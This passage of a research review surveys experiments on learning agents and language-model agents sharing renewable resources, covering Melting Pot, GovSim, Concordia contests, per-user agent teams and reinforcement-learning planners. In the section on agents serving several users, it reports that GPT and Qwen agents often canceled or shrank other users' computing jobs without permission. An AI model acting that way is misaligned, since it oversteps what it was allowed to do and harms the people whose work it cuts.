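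*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trained agents on five games from the suite and tested them on a sixth. This test measures how well agents cope with new rules rather than new partners.

Results from training games can still show whether a group of learners depletes its orchard, and whether a new learning method or reward changes that when everything else stays the same. Most of what researchers know about commons harvest comes from experiments of this kind. These results are also suitable for evaluating a team whose owner controls all its members and will never replace them.

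Substrate scores can't show what happens when unfamiliar players join. The ranking of methods may then reverse, as it did for prosocial and selfish V-MPO agents on the Open map in 2021. Papers would be easier to compare if they stated whether their results came from a substrate or a scenario, which version of the suite they used, and which players the average includes.

Some recent work does test agents with partners they have not trained with. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to estimate where an out-of-sight partner is and what it will do next. They then tested the agents with three unfamiliar official bots in a two-player version of Cooperative Mining. The agents averaged 213.5 points, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two earlier methods. But the setup assumes that both players want the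 same thing, so it tests coordination with a stranger but not resistance to one that overharvests.

*Molten Pot*, presented in 2026, keeps the conflicting interests. It provides about a terabyte of recorded play from 47 scenarios in five Melting Pot games, for agents that must learn from recordings instead of by playing. Its hardest tests use kinds of partner that are missing from the training recordings. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, the differences from the recordings include new roles and bots that retaliate after a different number of offenses. The researchers tried four standard methods, and all had clear difficulty learning strategies that worked with different partners.

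## Language-model agents and people in shared-resource games

Nearly all the agents described so far started with random moves and learned from rewards over thousands of episodes. A language model, which learns mainly by predicting text, already has information about overfishing when the game starts. It can read the rules and may be able to talk to the other players. But its weights usually stay fixed during play, so it can adapt only through what it reads and writes. People also bring knowledge and language to the game, and they keep learning as they play.

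### Turning the grid into text

Players in Melting Pot receive images, so researchers have to decide what input to give a language model and how much of the play to leave to ordinary code.

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had trouble interpreting a grid of symbols, so the researchers gave them a sentence about each nearby object, with its coordinates. GPT-4 chose a high-level action, such as going to a position or immobilizing a named player, and code computed the steps. The agents also stored memories, made plans and regularly wrote down general conclusions.

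In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) used models with only 2 to 4 billion parameters. These models earned no reward when they had to choose every step. In Clean Up, one of them fired the cleaning beam on 96 percent of its turns but never turned to face the dirt. Mao and Perrault therefore gave each agent a menu of short, currently possible tasks, such as eating a particular apple, and a planning program carried out the task the agent chose.

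In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues had larger models choose every step themselves. Each prompt included an 11-by-11 map made of letters, the result of each possible move, the agent's last 15 steps and its own notes. Five agents played five trials of up to 400 steps, so a single episode could take 10,000 model calls. This is probably why they ran only three episodes per model in each game.

Scores from these setups depend on the code around a model as well as the model itself. In commons harvest, Mao and Perrault's untrained agents collected about 77 apples with the menu and none without it.

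### Results on harvest maps

The GPT-4 agents in the 2024 study played in groups of three on a map with six trees. Agents with no assigned personality earned the most, followed by selfish agents and then agents instructed to cooperate. The researchers attribute this mainly to zapping, which removed a player for five steps and so reduced the pressure on the trees, but which cooperative agents rarely used. All types of agent were about equally likely to approach the last apple on a tree, so the instruction to cooperate changed how agents treated one another but had little effect on how they harvested.

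Specific information about a partner had a clearer effect. When the researchers told the agents that one named player was selfish, the other two aimed 86 percent of their attacks at that player.

Mao and Perrault tested seven agents on a Melting Pot harvest map with six patches. Untrained agents stripped every patch by about step 200. After reinforcement learning with the team's total harvest as the reward, about 2.5 patches survived to the end of the 400 steps. The harvest rose only from 77 to 98 apples, partly because apples left on the map at the end earn no reward. About two agents harvested while the rest waited. This suits a shared reward, but the waiting agents would do poorly if each agent kept its own apples.

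The strongest recent models also failed to preserve an orchard. Guo and colleagues tested eight models in the *OpenSocialJax* version of commons harvest. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, and no team's orchard lasted a full trial. Hidden rules link an apple's color and ripeness to its value and to how fast its site regrows, but the prompt explains that a patch eaten bare never recovers. The table shows five of the eight models, and its last column is a rough estimate from the other two columns.

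| Model | Points per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 14 |

Claude's orchards lasted much longer than the other models' orchards, but its agents ate only two or three more apples each. Much of their lead came from better timing, as they picked 72 percent of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 35 to 52 percent for the other models.

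After the first trial, one Claude agent wrote a note never to take the last three apples of a patch. The orchards lasted longest in the second trial and collapsed sooner in later trials. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back did not benefit them. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model, but the agents could not talk, so none could propose a limit.

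The prompt told these agents the consequence of overharvesting, which the 2017 learners had to discover, and they still depleted the orchard. It also told each agent that only its own points counted, so the results don't show how the models would behave if they were instructed to look after the group.

To check the incentives, Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. The selfish copies earned more regardless of how many of their four partners cared about the group. Defection was therefore favored by both greed (the gain from exploiting cooperative partners) and fear (the risk of being exploited by selfish ones). In the researchers' earlier *SocialJax* tests of commons harvest, only fear favored defection.

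### GovSim: a lake, a pasture and a river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. There is no map. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

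If the lake holds *h* tons, the group can take *h*/2 without reducing next month's stock. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If the group takes 60, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. If it takes 60 again, the remaining 20 grow back only to 40, which is not enough for a third catch of 60.

The other two tasks use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each unit of output pollutes 1 percent of a river.

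Piatti and colleagues ran each task five times per model, for a total of 15 runs. These are results for models available in 2024:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
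| Eight other models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

An agent that took 10 units every month would have collected 120. An average of 20 means the group used up all 100 units without letting any grow back, and most of the weaker models did this in the first month.

Many of these failures came from poor reasoning as well as competition. When a model had to choose a harvest without any group interaction, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource longer in the group game. The 2017 learners, by contrast, managed an orchard well when alone.

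Discussion helped the better models. Without it, agents overused the resource by about 22 percent more. In most conversations, the agents agreed to limit their use to the sustainable level or less, much as people had done in Janssen and Ostrom's laboratory experiments.

The researchers also tested universalization, the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence gave agents the sustainable limit, which many models struggled to work out, so the gain may have come from the number rather than moral reasoning.

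Agreements were vulnerable to newcomers. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximize its own profit. Only a third of these runs lasted 12 months. In one that did, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after the others objected. The setup resembles a Melting Pot resident test, except that the residents can argue with the newcomer.

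Later studies changed the game, so their scores are hard to compare with these. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removed both the discussion and the universalization sentence, on the grounds that the sentence supplies reasoning the agents should do for themselves. *Social Priors* (2026) kept the discussion but replaced one of five agents with a model fine-tuned to be prosocial or antisocial. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used groups of three as well as five and combined several measures into one weighted score. Current models therefore need to be tested under the original rules to determine how much they have improved on GPT-4o's 8 out of 15.

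### Melting Pot's method in conversation

The follow-up to the 2023 contest used Melting Pot's test design but replaced the grid with conversation. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In Concordia, agents describe in words what they try to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens.

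The 2024 contest had five substrates:

- friends choosing a pub together;
- merchants haggling over prices;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
- a reality show built around the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt.

None of them involved harvesting a resource that grows back. The organizers kept the resident and visitor modes and tested the entries on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

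They also tried to fix a flaw in the 2023 contest, where agents could score well by attacking strangers. Most scenarios offered gains that an agent could get only by cooperating, though some included uncooperative partners to test whether agents would adapt. The scoring scale ran from the lowest to the highest result theoretically possible, so unlike Melting Pot's, it did not depend on how well a trained exploiter did.

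Every team had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one. Teams submitted only the code around the model, such as memory and planning routines.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which averaged 0.426 on the scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than a reference agent that the organizers called rational. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The best entries differed from the reference agent mainly in their skill at persuasion.

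These scores describe what teams could do with a small model from 2024. Some agents lost track of their goals or produced irrelevant text, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to willingness to cooperate. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the public set.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

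Language-model agents increasingly work for different people who share a calendar, a budget or a computer system. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team of agents, one for each user. They built 77 scenarios and tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all of their jobs. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. In a third, programmers had to get fixes approved before a deadline. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result when team members could message one another. For the clinic, it shows the share of urgent patients who were seen in time without another patient losing out.

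| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Software fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. Coordinators honored one user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

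Competition between users explains only part of the gap. Many agents with a share of the computing budget never acted. Among Sonnet 5 agents with a share, the proportion that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but Opus 5 agents never did.

Being able to talk did not always help. In the budget task, teams that couldn't exchange messages failed almost completely. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't exchange messages but could still read shared patient notes succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for teams that could talk. In the group bookings, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to read it before ordering.

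Different fixes worked in different environments. In the budget task, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent. For bookings, the researchers reran failed episodes and stopped agents from ordering while they had unread messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request in 73 percent of the reruns, compared with 46 percent without this rule.

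These results show that agents can waste a shared resource when none of them takes responsibility for setting priorities, even if none of them is greedy. The four tasks didn't test whether separate agents will overharvest a renewable resource, because none had a stock that grew back faster when agents left more of it.

### When every agent is a copy

Copies of one language model can also fail to divide a task because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose where to send requests and could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups, the researchers gave all the agents the same number, and in others they gave each agent a different number.

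| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

In total, the agents sent almost the same number of requests to the main option in both number conditions. Different numbers helped because they spread those requests more evenly across groups. Different numbers didn't help another model, Haiku, whose agents always chose the main option.

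In the fishery experiments by Danassis and colleagues, by contrast, a number shared by all agents was enough, because each agent had trained its own policy and two agents could learn to respond to the same number differently. Copies of a fixed model have no separate training to make them different.

Mao and Perrault found a related problem when they trained copies of an agent together. In Clean Up, seven agents that shared one set of weights averaged 0.1 apples, while seven with separate weights averaged 93 and split into cleaners and eaters. In commons harvest, where agents don't need different jobs, the averages were close, at 90 and 96. Each figure comes from a single training run.

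### Policies that allocate resources to people

A policy trained with reinforcement learning can also help people manage a resource by acting as a planner instead of a player. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a repeated game in which a planner hands out resources from a common pool. Each person can keep what they receive or return some of it with interest.

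Suppose the pool gives someone 10 units and whatever they return grows by half. If they return 8, the pool gets 12 back and they keep 2. If they return nothing, the pool loses 10. The planner drains the pool if it keeps funding people who return nothing, but people can't return anything unless they receive funding first.

The researchers first trained neural networks to behave like human players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a planner on these simulated players to maximize the players' total return. This avoided running thousands of training games with real people. When the planner later allocated resources to human participants, it encouraged them to contribute enough to sustain the pool.

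The people in this game did not have to devise or agree on a harvesting rule, because the planner controlled how much each person received. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), contrasts this top-down approach with the self-government that Ostrom studied. The planner resembles the outside authority that Hardin thought necessary, although it relied on people choosing to give something back.

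*Deep mechanism design* suggests that a planner could also help in a commons game by using incentives or penalties to move the group from an equilibrium of overuse to one in which everyone limits their use.

In a related experiment, *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) had groups of 16 people play a cooperation game for real money. A planner recommended making or breaking the links that determined who interacted with whom. By the end, people cooperated 77.7 percent of the time in the 13 groups with the planner, compared with 42.8 percent in 11 groups whose links never changed.

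This game had no stock to deplete, so its results don't show that the planner could save a fishery. The armed agent in the 2017 harvest experiment protected apples by driving others away, and earlier strategies for human networks also separated defectors from cooperators. The trained planner instead moved defectors to parts of the network where they were more likely to start cooperating.
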